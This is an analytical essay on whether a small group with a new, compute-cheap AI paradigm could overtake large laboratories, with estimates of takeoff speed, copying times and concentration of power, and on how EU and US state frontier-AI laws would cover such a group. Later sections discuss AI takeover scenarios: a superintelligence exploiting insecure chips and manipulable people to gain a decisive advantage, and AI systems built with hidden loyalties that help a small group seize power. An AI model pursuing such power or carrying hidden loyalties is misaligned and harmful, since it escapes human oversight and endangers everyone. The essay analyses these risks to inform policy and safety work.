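Byrnes doesn't expect the new paradigm to be easy to find, but he thinks that once it starts to do impressive things that point towards AGI, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. The example group's 40 people could do 30 person-years of work in nine months. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years.

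A language model becomes useful early because it can imitate what people have written, but a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. For a long time, language models would outperform it at every task, so few people would pay attention to it. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do valuable intellectual work, it would have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence. He therefore expects that shortly before superintelligence, the method will be about as obscure as probabilistic programming, which now has a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters.

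Greenblatt doubts that a simple core means the remaining work would be quick. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet it took many years of research to get from that core to the present models. Another commenter argues that evolution improves a design in small steps, each useful in itself, so the brain might combine something like 20 separate innovations. A team that had found a few of them might have an AI that was very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and would still face years of work. Byrnes answers that a partial copy of the brain wouldn't be impressive, because it would still be worse than a language model. If researchers get stuck on details, he expects them to find help in the 100,000 or so existing papers on how the brain works.

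Developers could also combine the new method with imitation. Greenblatt expects them to do this because it would make early versions useful sooner, and the results would then improve more gradually and in public view. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. For example, when Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means. Byrnes suspects she would learn more slowly if part of her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations.

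DeepSeek's experience favours Greenblatt here. R1, which also learned from worked examples, handled general requests far better than R1-Zero, which hadn't. R1 was still a language model, so this is only indirect evidence about a brain-like system. But it shows that developers can gain a lot from combining the two kinds of learning, so they would have strong reason to try it.

### What algorithmic progress says about a new paradigm

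The argument depends largely on whether a new kind of AI quickly approaches its best efficiency or improves through a long series of discoveries. Byrnes examined this question in February 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If language models became efficient through thousands of person-years of small improvements, a brain-like system might need a similar amount of work.

Byrnes argues that they didn't. Leaving aside the transformer itself and the proper choice of its settings, he estimates that better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of 10 in training compute since 2018. He allows up to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and 2 for whatever the research had missed:

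3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9

Better data and better use of hardware also brought large gains. But the gains from using hardware better are limited, since a chip can't be more than fully used, and Byrnes expects a brain-like system not to depend on training data the way language models do.

He checks the story against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, while Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could break down as

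6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

He takes the hardware factor from Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar has risen 30% a year. The other three factors are rough guesses he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

His main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier researchers had estimated algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, but the paper's small experiments could account for a factor of less than 10. Because most of the gains grow with the size of the training run, MIT FutureTech's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that the apparently steady stream of inventions may be mostly the effect of larger runs.

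This evidence partly supports Byrnes, because if a few big ideas produced most of the progress, a new paradigm might not need a long series of small ones. But a small group might not recognise an idea that helps mainly in large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says the evidence could form part of an argument for or against an explosion in AI software progress. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would need so little compute that researchers could test it far more often than they can test language models. That answers the worry about large experiments only if his earlier premise about compute is right.

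Byrnes doubts that there is a long series of discoveries to be made, but he quotes Dario Amodei, who describes one. Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds ways to save compute, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. To reach a 140-fold saving that its rivals lack, the example group would need about 27 discoveries with a factor of 1.2, seven with a factor of 2, or slightly more than two with a factor of 10, and its rivals would have to miss all of them. Byrnes thinks that Amodei is partly counting hardware improvements as algorithmic ones, but he admits that it feels strange to correct Amodei, since he has never trained a language model himself.

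A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that Byrnes leaves out the most important recent advances. The commenter argues that reinforcement learning and training on human preferences are efficiency gains too, because they let a much smaller model match a larger one trained without them. Byrnes accepts that they matter but puts them in a separate category that he doesn't try to measure. Since Epoch AI credits reasoning models with the recent acceleration, that is a large omission from any account of how much language models have improved since 2018. Counting these advances wouldn't necessarily support the view that progress comes from a long series of small discoveries, though. R1-Zero's cheap gain in reasoning looks more like the sudden advance Byrnes has in mind, although it depended on a strong base model.

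### Takeoff without self-improvement

Many people who expect a sharp takeoff, one that lasts months or less, think AI systems will bring it about by improving themselves. Byrnes thinks that it would be sharp even if people did all the research. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *AI 2027* assumes that language models become ever harder to improve, but that effort grows even faster because AIs are doing the research. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to be easy to improve once it works, so ordinary effort would be enough to reach superintelligence quickly. He expects self-improvement to come late and only shorten that time further.

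He estimates that this period would last at most two years. At the other extreme, a single training run could start with a system that no one considers relevant to AGI and end with a superintelligence. That system wouldn't know everything, but it could work out almost anything it needed, much as a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot in a few hours.

One reply, suggested by Christiano's reasoning, is that these advantages needn't all arrive together at the end, because developers can add neurons, speed and copies before a system reaches human level to make up for what it still lacks. Byrnes answers that takeoff would be slow only if something held progress back, and he can't think what that would be. Greenblatt suggests it could be inefficiency. He expects the first system of a new kind that matches top experts to use perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, and thinks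 closing this gap would take a good deal of research.

### Which group could use the method first

If Greenblatt is right about the early versions, the example group would lose the race even with the new method in hand:

1,000 × 3 × 10^23 FLOP = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 80 times the compute of the group's largest run, but less than Grok 4 used. A large laboratory could build that version immediately, while the group would have to wait until further research had greatly reduced the compute required. Greenblatt expects someone with a big cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

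In May 2026 Scott Alexander made a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, answering people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, he says, but they spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. Any frontier laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

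Alexander estimates the date of the next paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which we should expect to wait about as long for the next event as we have since the last one. If the last event was a years ago, a common form of the rule gives

chance that the next comes within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within about 16. This is close to Byrnes's own guess that the new paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but the agreement is only weak support for that guess because the rule uses no information about AI beyond two dates.

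Alexander also says that frontier laboratories won't risk new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If that improvement stopped, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing alternatives. Until then, a small group faces less competition in pursuing unusual methods. Whether it could finish before the laboratories turned to its idea depends on how much of its work they can see. Byrnes expects the system he describes to look unimpressive until very late, which would give rivals little reason to copy it. But he also thinks the dangerous work consists of researchers experimenting with small models and publishing their results and code, so a laboratory that read their papers could start from the same point.

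Cheap training would also give the group many more rivals. Byrnes expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. If a run costs $28,000, the example group's $25 million would pay for more attempts than a university department could afford, but rivals would not need that much money to compete. Byrnes's argument therefore supports the claim that some small group could be first more strongly than the claim that any particular one would be.

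The commenter who favoured language models gave a 3% chance to an extreme scenario in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built a powerful AI. The commenter also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, by a factor of about two to one, because the sudden scenario gave no reason to expect that investment. The example group has over 40 times as much hardware as the small team and could take longer than two weeks, so its chances in this respect are better than the 3% suggests. The commenter also guessed that there is a 10% chance that someone will make a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute, before AI systems can do all AI research themselves. This guess is more relevant to the example group. An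 advance of that size would more than cover the factor of 140, but the 10% includes advances made inside the large laboratories.

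## What a small group's lead would do to takeoff and to concentration

Suppose the example group finds a method that puts it ahead of every large laboratory. The breakthrough could change who controls AI if the group gains an advantage that would remain after the method was copied, such as hardware, a large income or a still more capable AI, before its rivals can learn the method and train a model with it. Otherwise, the lead will be as brief as Poetiq's or Land's.

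### How long copying takes

AlphaFold 2 is the best-documented case. DeepMind presented its results in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in predicting protein shapes, but described the system only in outline. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features of the system that they learned about at CASP14. For example, AlphaFold 2 passed information back and forth between a protein's sequence and a map of the distances between the protein's parts, and adjusted the positions of atoms directly.

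The academics had no published method to follow, so they tried many ways of combining these features. Their first network did considerably better than their own earlier system, which had been the next best after AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. Letting the network work on the three-dimensional structure at the same time as the sequence and the distances improved it further.

They released the result, RoseTTAFold, about seven months after the contest and a month before DeepMind published its method and code. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, perhaps partly because their GPUs had too little memory to train on whole large proteins. But it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins in a continuing blind test, and its predictions helped solve four structures that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The copy therefore had much of AlphaFold 2's practical value.

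The example group's rivals could need more or less than seven months to copy it. They might need longer because Baek's team already led the academic field and had heard DeepMind's main ideas, while a secretive group might give no hints. They might need less time because a large laboratory would have about a thousand times more hardware than the example group, while the academics had less than DeepMind. Copying has also been faster with language models. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

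A method can spread when people gossip, when researchers change employers, or when others reconstruct it from public information. Epoch AI adds a "four-minute mile" effect, named after the running record: once one laboratory has done something, the others know it is possible and try to repeat it. The group could therefore prompt rivals to try to repeat its result just by publishing a score.

Large laboratories guard against such leaks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

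The group's own plans would also take months. Flapping Airplanes raised its next $1 billion nine months after its first $180 million, and AlexNet's makers sold their company within five months of presenting their results. A large training run might take three months. These times are close enough to the copying times that neither side has a clear advantage.

### Four outcomes

What happens next depends mainly on whether rivals learn the method and whether more compute still improves the results.

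| | More compute still improves the results | More compute adds little |
|---|---|---|
| **The method stays secret** | The group must raise money or sell | A few people hold the capability |
| **Rivals learn the method** | The large laboratories regain the lead | Very many people can have the capability |

These are extremes, and a method could move from one cell to another, for example if the secret leaks or researchers later find a way to use more compute.

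### When more compute still helps

If the new method gives the group a private multiplier of 200, its largest run, 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, counts for as much as 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method. A laboratory that uses the old method for a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would then be behind by a factor of 1.44.

If the method stays secret, this lead is still fragile. Suppose the laboratory's training runs grow fourfold a year, in line with the forecasts for OpenAI's and Anthropic's hardware in 2026. If the group's runs stay the same size, the laboratory catches up in

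log(1.44) ÷ log(4) = 0.26 years

or about three months, without learning anything about the method.

The group would need much more hardware. At the prices it usually pays, a run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $700 million and occupy 160,000 GPUs for three months. The group might be able to raise the money, since investors gave Flapping Airplanes $1 billion before it had reported any measured gain in data efficiency. It could also prove its result without explaining it, as Pathway did when an outside evaluator tested its network without seeing the internals. Finding 160,000 GPUs at short notice would be harder. If the group succeeded, it would no longer be small, since it would have a large laboratory's hardware as well as a 200-fold advantage in method.

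Selling the method would be quicker. A single buyer with exclusive use of it would gain a 200-fold advantage over other laboratories with similar hardware. AI development would then be more concentrated than before the breakthrough, even though a small group had made it.

The result is different if rivals copy the method. Suppose one large laboratory spends three months working it out and three months training a model with it. The table gives each side's compute as the amount it would need to get the same results with the old method.

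| Time | Example group | Large laboratory | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 3.6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 | Laboratory, 140 times |
| Day of the discovery | 7.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | Group, 1.4 times |
| Six months later | 7.2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^29 | Laboratory, 140 times |

If the laboratory copies the method in full, the group ends up exactly as far behind as it began. The full method makes compute 200 times as effective, but the laboratory could overtake the group with a version that makes its compute only 1.5 times as effective. RoseTTAFold fell short of AlphaFold 2 partly for lack of hardware, which a large laboratory would have.

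The copying would also speed up AI progress far more than the original discovery did. On the first day, the best AI in the world would improve by an amount equivalent to having 1.44 times the compute. Six months later, its total gain would be equivalent to having 200 times the compute. That factor of 200 equals 2.3 years of progress at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, or 4.8 years at the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found.

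If the jump also makes a new capability possible, only the largest developers will have it at first. Pilz and colleagues expect these developers to face less competition, or even hold a full monopoly, until further improvements make the capability affordable to others.

### When more compute adds little

If more compute adds little capability, a rival that learns the method can't use its hardware to move far ahead. The capability then spreads to everyone who can afford the training, which could mean tens of thousands of actors in the extreme case Byrnes describes in *Foom & Doom 1*.

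Owners of large data centres would still have the advantage of being able to run more copies of their AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the owners could use these copies for defence, even after their AI had lost its lead. For example, many copies could search software for weaknesses before attackers find them. Defence may be much harder in biology, where an excellent protein predictor might not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse predictor.

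If the method is cheap and secret, a few people have a capability that no one else has, and they don't need investors, a buyer or customers to keep it. Byrnes thinks developers of a very cheap AI would feel little pressure to earn revenue and would rather improve it, so they might never release it. Of the four outcomes, this one concentrates control the most, and outsiders would be least likely to notice it.

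Keeping the secret would be difficult with 40 employees. Suppose that each person who knows the whole method has a 5% chance a year of taking it elsewhere. The chance that it stays secret for a year is

0.95^40 = 13% if all 40 know it

0.95^5 = 77% if only five know it

The 5% is only an illustration. A rival could make the same discovery independently, but a group that wants to keep the method to itself has a strong reason to tell fewer of its own people, which concentrates control further.

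Secrecy could also make takeoff slower and safer. Byrnes expects takeoff to become much sharper if people learn how the new AI works, because so many would then race to build it. A group that was far ahead and kept its method secret could use some of its lead for testing. He thinks this would gain months at best, and that secrecy would also prevent public assessments of the risk and most outside safety research.

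### AI that does AI research

Large laboratories increasingly use their own AI systems to develop better ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on this, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

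The 26% is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads, not the amount by which research has sped up. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that laboratories have no standard way to measure these shares and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. An outside estimate, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses with low confidence that AI was speeding up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55, not 4. But AI's role may be growing quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

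Automated research might seem to favour small groups. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, as The Decoder reports. But AI researchers need compute to run on. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 830 times as much hardware as the example group has. If the group ran the same kind of agents and gave them the same share of its hardware, it would have

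30,000 ÷ 830 = about 36 agents

or roughly one for each employee. The true number would be lower, because Anthropic's hardware grew between December and August. The group could give its agents a larger share, but then it would have less compute for the experiments they proposed. It could also rent agents from a large laboratory, which would be both its supplier and its rival.

Scale also makes copying faster, because a laboratory with 30,000 agents can have many of them test guesses about how a competitor's new method works.

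Whether this turns a small lead into a permanent one depends on how strongly AI progress feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without more people or hardware. Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

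a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the degree to which improved algorithms directly speed up further discoveries, b is the degree to which improved AI capability speeds them up, and c is the degree to which improved algorithms raise that capability. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c, the total, a + bc, is 0.8, so progress slows down unless someone adds people or hardware. If AI became much more useful in research and b rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

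Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly calculate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. Progress doesn't yet seem to meet the threshold, but they find evidence that the gain per point is rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

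Below the threshold, a one-time improvement in method doesn't lead to ever faster progress. The group would still need more people and hardware, and a large laboratory could pay for them out of its income. Above the threshold, even a few months' head start could be very valuable, because the leader's progress would accelerate while its rivals were still copying its method. But a large laboratory is more likely to cross the threshold first, since it has more AI researchers and more compute for their experiments.

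Lack of compute could also limit the feedback. If an AI researcher's ideas are useful only after large experiments, a laboratory with better AI but no extra chips will soon run out of compute to test them. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of progress that end when one part of the system reaches its limit, as software does once it keeps a chip fully busy. And AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

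### If the AI researchers are cheap

A sufficiently cheap method could remove the large laboratories' advantage, at least for a while. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable as a person, the example group's 1,400 GPUs could run at least 1,400 such researchers, 35 for each employee. Even if all of the 30 person-years that he allows for the last stretch to superintelligence were still to be done, they could finish in

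30 ÷ 1,400 = 0.021 years, or about eight days

This assumes that the researchers can divide the work perfectly and don't have to wait for long training runs. With delays, the work might take weeks or months. But a laboratory with a thousand times more hardware would gain little from it if so little work remained.

This case, the most favourable to the group, requires that the method be cheap, that the remaining research be short, and that rivals still not know the method. If rivals learned it, they could run the same researchers on their own hardware, and OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could have run about 1.7 million of them. If Greenblatt is right that the first versions will be expensive to train, the group couldn't build one.

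### Compute, capability and political power

People who worry about the concentration of AI may mean compute, capability or political power. Compute is concentrated when a few organisations control most of the hardware. Capability is concentrated when only a few can do something valuable or dangerous with AI. Political power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions everyone else has to accept.

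A small group's breakthrough would separate capability, hardware and political power. On the first day, the group would have the most capable AI, about a thousandth of OpenAI's hardware and no political power. Measuring concentration by counting chips would show no change. If the method later became public and stayed cheap, capability would be widely spread, while a few companies would still own most of the hardware.

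Capability can also be concentrated in one field and widespread in another. Fogelson and colleagues say that in software engineering, synthetic biology and persuasion, the outcome will depend on whether the useful measure has an upper limit. A small group could therefore end a large laboratory's dominance in one of these fields without reducing its lead in the others.

A company can also lose its lead in AI capability without losing its influence. Pilz and colleagues describe how a company can build its model into products that people already use, so that switching is inconvenient even when a rival's model is as good. OpenAI or Google could keep most of its customers, and its access to governments, for some time after a small group overtook it.

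### Decisive strategic advantage

With a large enough lead, capability could become political power directly. Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a lead that would let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. That takes far more than being first on a benchmark. The holder must be able to overpower all its rivals, but it might choose not to. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the fact that it didn't take over the world doesn't settle whether it could have.

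Bostrom's argument, like the one about copying, compares two periods of time, here the length of takeoff and the leader's lead over its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts two months and the rival is six months behind, the leader reaches superintelligence before the rival begins its own takeoff. If takeoff lasts two years, the rival has 18 months to respond. Bostrom therefore thought that a fast takeoff would probably leave one project in control and that a slow one would more likely leave several.

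Byrnes thinks such an advantage is hard to avoid. He describes the world as full of "free energy", meaning unused opportunities to gain power, such as profitable businesses that no one has started, chips with poor security and people whom a skilled manipulator could win over. A more competent AI can use more of these opportunities, so a superintelligence would find some where a weaker AI found none.

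Christiano has suggested that safe AI systems could use up these opportunities before a dangerous system arrived. Byrnes replies that this would work only if the steps between successive AIs were very small. Even if AIs of modest ability had been spreading around the world for five years, a far more intelligent one could still outbid or defeat them all when it came. He argues that adding two or four stages in between wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be large enough to give its holder overwhelming power. He also thinks early gains would grow, since an AI that took control of some chips could use them to get more.

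Hanson and Christiano expect gradual progress, not a sudden large step. They think companies and governments will already have strong AI systems when the next such system appears, so its owner will face real opposition. Greenblatt and Alexander expect a large laboratory to take such a step before a small group could. The dispute is mostly about how large the steps will be, and past AI progress can't settle it, because no step so far has produced anything close to a superintelligence.

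The two sides also sometimes have different holders of power in mind. Bostrom's holder can be a group of people, but Byrnes is writing about an AI that could itself defeat all competition. If the example group built such an AI and couldn't control it, its 40 members would gain no power and would be in as much danger as everyone else.

If a small group could control its AI, the danger would be what the group chose to do with it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. Someone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace these people might not refuse. The report describes three ways this could help a small group. Leaders could give government or military work to AI systems loyal only to them. Developers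 could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then install. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson and his co-authors focus mainly on heads of state, military leaders and the heads of large AI projects. A 40-person startup runs no systems for an army or a ministry, so at first it could rely only on exclusive access to advanced AI. A president or the head of a large laboratory who took over the startup's method could also use AI systems that were openly or secretly loyal to them.

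## Whether present rules would notice the small group

Governments could test the group's AI or prepare for its effects only if they knew it existed. The main AI laws in force in December 2026 or taking effect in January mostly cover developers that use a lot of compute or have high revenue. The example group has no revenue, and its largest training run uses 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose this run produces a model as capable as the best in the world.

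Each of these laws uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the compute of the group's run. In California, New York and Illinois it is 10^26 FLOP, about 28 times the run.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible for narrow models above that threshold and versatile ones below it. The group's training run uses 36 times that much compute, so its model is almost certainly general-purpose if it can generate language.

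Once it releases the model in the EU, the group must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission would learn from the summary that the model exists. But none of these duties requires the group to test the model for dangerous abilities.

That requirement applies only to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The group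 would therefore cross the threshold if it spent another 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of its yearly compute, on such work for the same model.

Even below the compute threshold, the group's model belongs in the stricter class because Article 51 also includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets this condition. The Commission's FAQ mentions the deadline only for models that reach the compute threshold, but the article itself refers to capabilities, so read literally it requires the group to report its own model.

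If the group doesn't, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It should then consider the model's training data, users, autonomy and access to tools, among other things. After six months the group could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons. So the Commission can act against a small developer, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties with fines. But it first has to learn how capable the model is. A published benchmark score might be enough to attract its attention.

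The duties also depend on whether the model is released. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A group that used its model only for further research would probably fall outside the Act. This matters most if the method is cheap and secret, because the group would then have little need for customers.

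Different rules apply if the group starts from someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company modifying a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission usually considers a change significant if it took more than a third of the original training compute. That measure can track capability poorly. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero cost less than 4% as much as V3's training but greatly improved the model's reasoning. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still count such a change as significant.

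### Three state laws and a White House accord

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model they release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

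The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers whose revenue, including that of companies they control or that control them, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. This last duty would be especially useful with a secretive developer, because it applies even if the developer releases nothing. But the example group doesn't meet even the first test.

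New York's law originally came closer to covering the group. As passed in 2025, the RAISE Act applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the law also covered models distilled from frontier ones at a compute cost above $5 million. The group's largest run costs exactly $5 million, but even if all its compute spending had counted, the group would have needed four years to reach $100 million.

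In 2026 New York replaced these tests with California's. Davis Polk confirms that the compute threshold is the same and that it counts later training of an existing model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It uses the same two tests but also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a risk plan begin a year later. The firm considers the three laws a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will offer their models in all three states.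 Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that a developer's location makes no difference if people in those states can use its models.

In September 2026 President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the promises. The example group didn't sign, and neither did any of the startups whose methods might help them overtake the signatories.

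| Rule | Trigger | Does it cover the group? | What could still bring the group in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Releasing a general-purpose model, usually one above 10^23 FLOP | Yes, on release in the EU | Nothing further needed |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes in law, but someone has to recognise the capabilities | Its own notification, designation by the Commission, or more training compute |
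| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties also need revenue above $500 million | No | A much larger run; for the heavier duties, large sales or a large parent company as well |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two tests | No | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | The same two tests | No | The same |
| White House accord | Signing | No | Signing |

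If more compute still improves the new method, the group may soon grow enough for the state laws to cover it. It would become a frontier developer in all three states as soon as it began a training run the size of Grok 4's, but the heavier duties would not apply until it had enough revenue. SSI could already be in this position. On the assumptions used earlier for its spending, its largest run would cost $140 million to $160 million, and 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at the example group's prices. SSI has no product, so the revenue test would exempt it from the heavier duties.

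### Why legislators chose size

A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before it starts training. Pinsent Masons note that, according to the AI Act's preamble, developers should know before a model is finished whether it will cross the compute threshold, because large training runs take a lot of planning. Capabilities are hard to predict, and a developer can measure them only after training at least part of the model, when dangerous ones may already exist.

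Outsiders can check size more easily too. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and an accountant can verify revenue. California's law requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must favour tests that are simple, that a developer can apply before training and that others can verify. It can recommend changes to the legislature but cannot make them itself.

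The rules also exempt companies based on size. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A student who fine-tunes a chatbot shouldn't need a safety department, and an annual audit that would be a minor expense for OpenAI could take a large part of a startup's budget. But the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

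SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same casualty threshold. A model from the example group could do that much harm as easily as an equally capable one from OpenAI, so a developer's size is useful only as a substitute for how much harm its models could do, which is harder to measure.

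For the best ordinary language models it has been a fairly good substitute, as the results of Mertens and colleagues suggest. But the access effect makes any fixed threshold weaker each year. The example group could match a model that today needs 10^26 FLOP after

log(28) ÷ log(3) = 3.0 years

if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or 1.4 years if it falls tenfold. It would need no private method, and its model would still be below the threshold.

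Rules based on training compute also miss abilities added without further training. Land's harness led on ARC-AGI-2 without any training run of its own. It was narrow and harmless, but these rules would also miss a harness built for a dangerous task.

### Lowering the thresholds

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If California lowered it every year so that it always corresponded to the same level of capability, the smallest regulated training run would quickly become cheaper.

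| Time | Threshold if the compute needed falls threefold a year | Cost | Threshold if it falls tenfold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | 10^26 FLOP | $139 million |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.1 million | 10^23 | $139,000 |
| After 5 years | 4.1 × 10^23 | $570,000 | 10^21 | $1,400 |

These costs are based on the example group's prices and don't account for cheaper chips. At the faster rate, the law would apply to many university students within five years. Their models might be as capable as those the law covers now, but the state would have to supervise far more people.

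Officials would also know only the public rate of progress. If the group had a private method with a multiplier of 200, California would have to divide its threshold by 200, to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, to cover the group, and do so before it knew the method existed. It would then also regulate every other developer whose run cost about $700,000, most of them with much weaker models.

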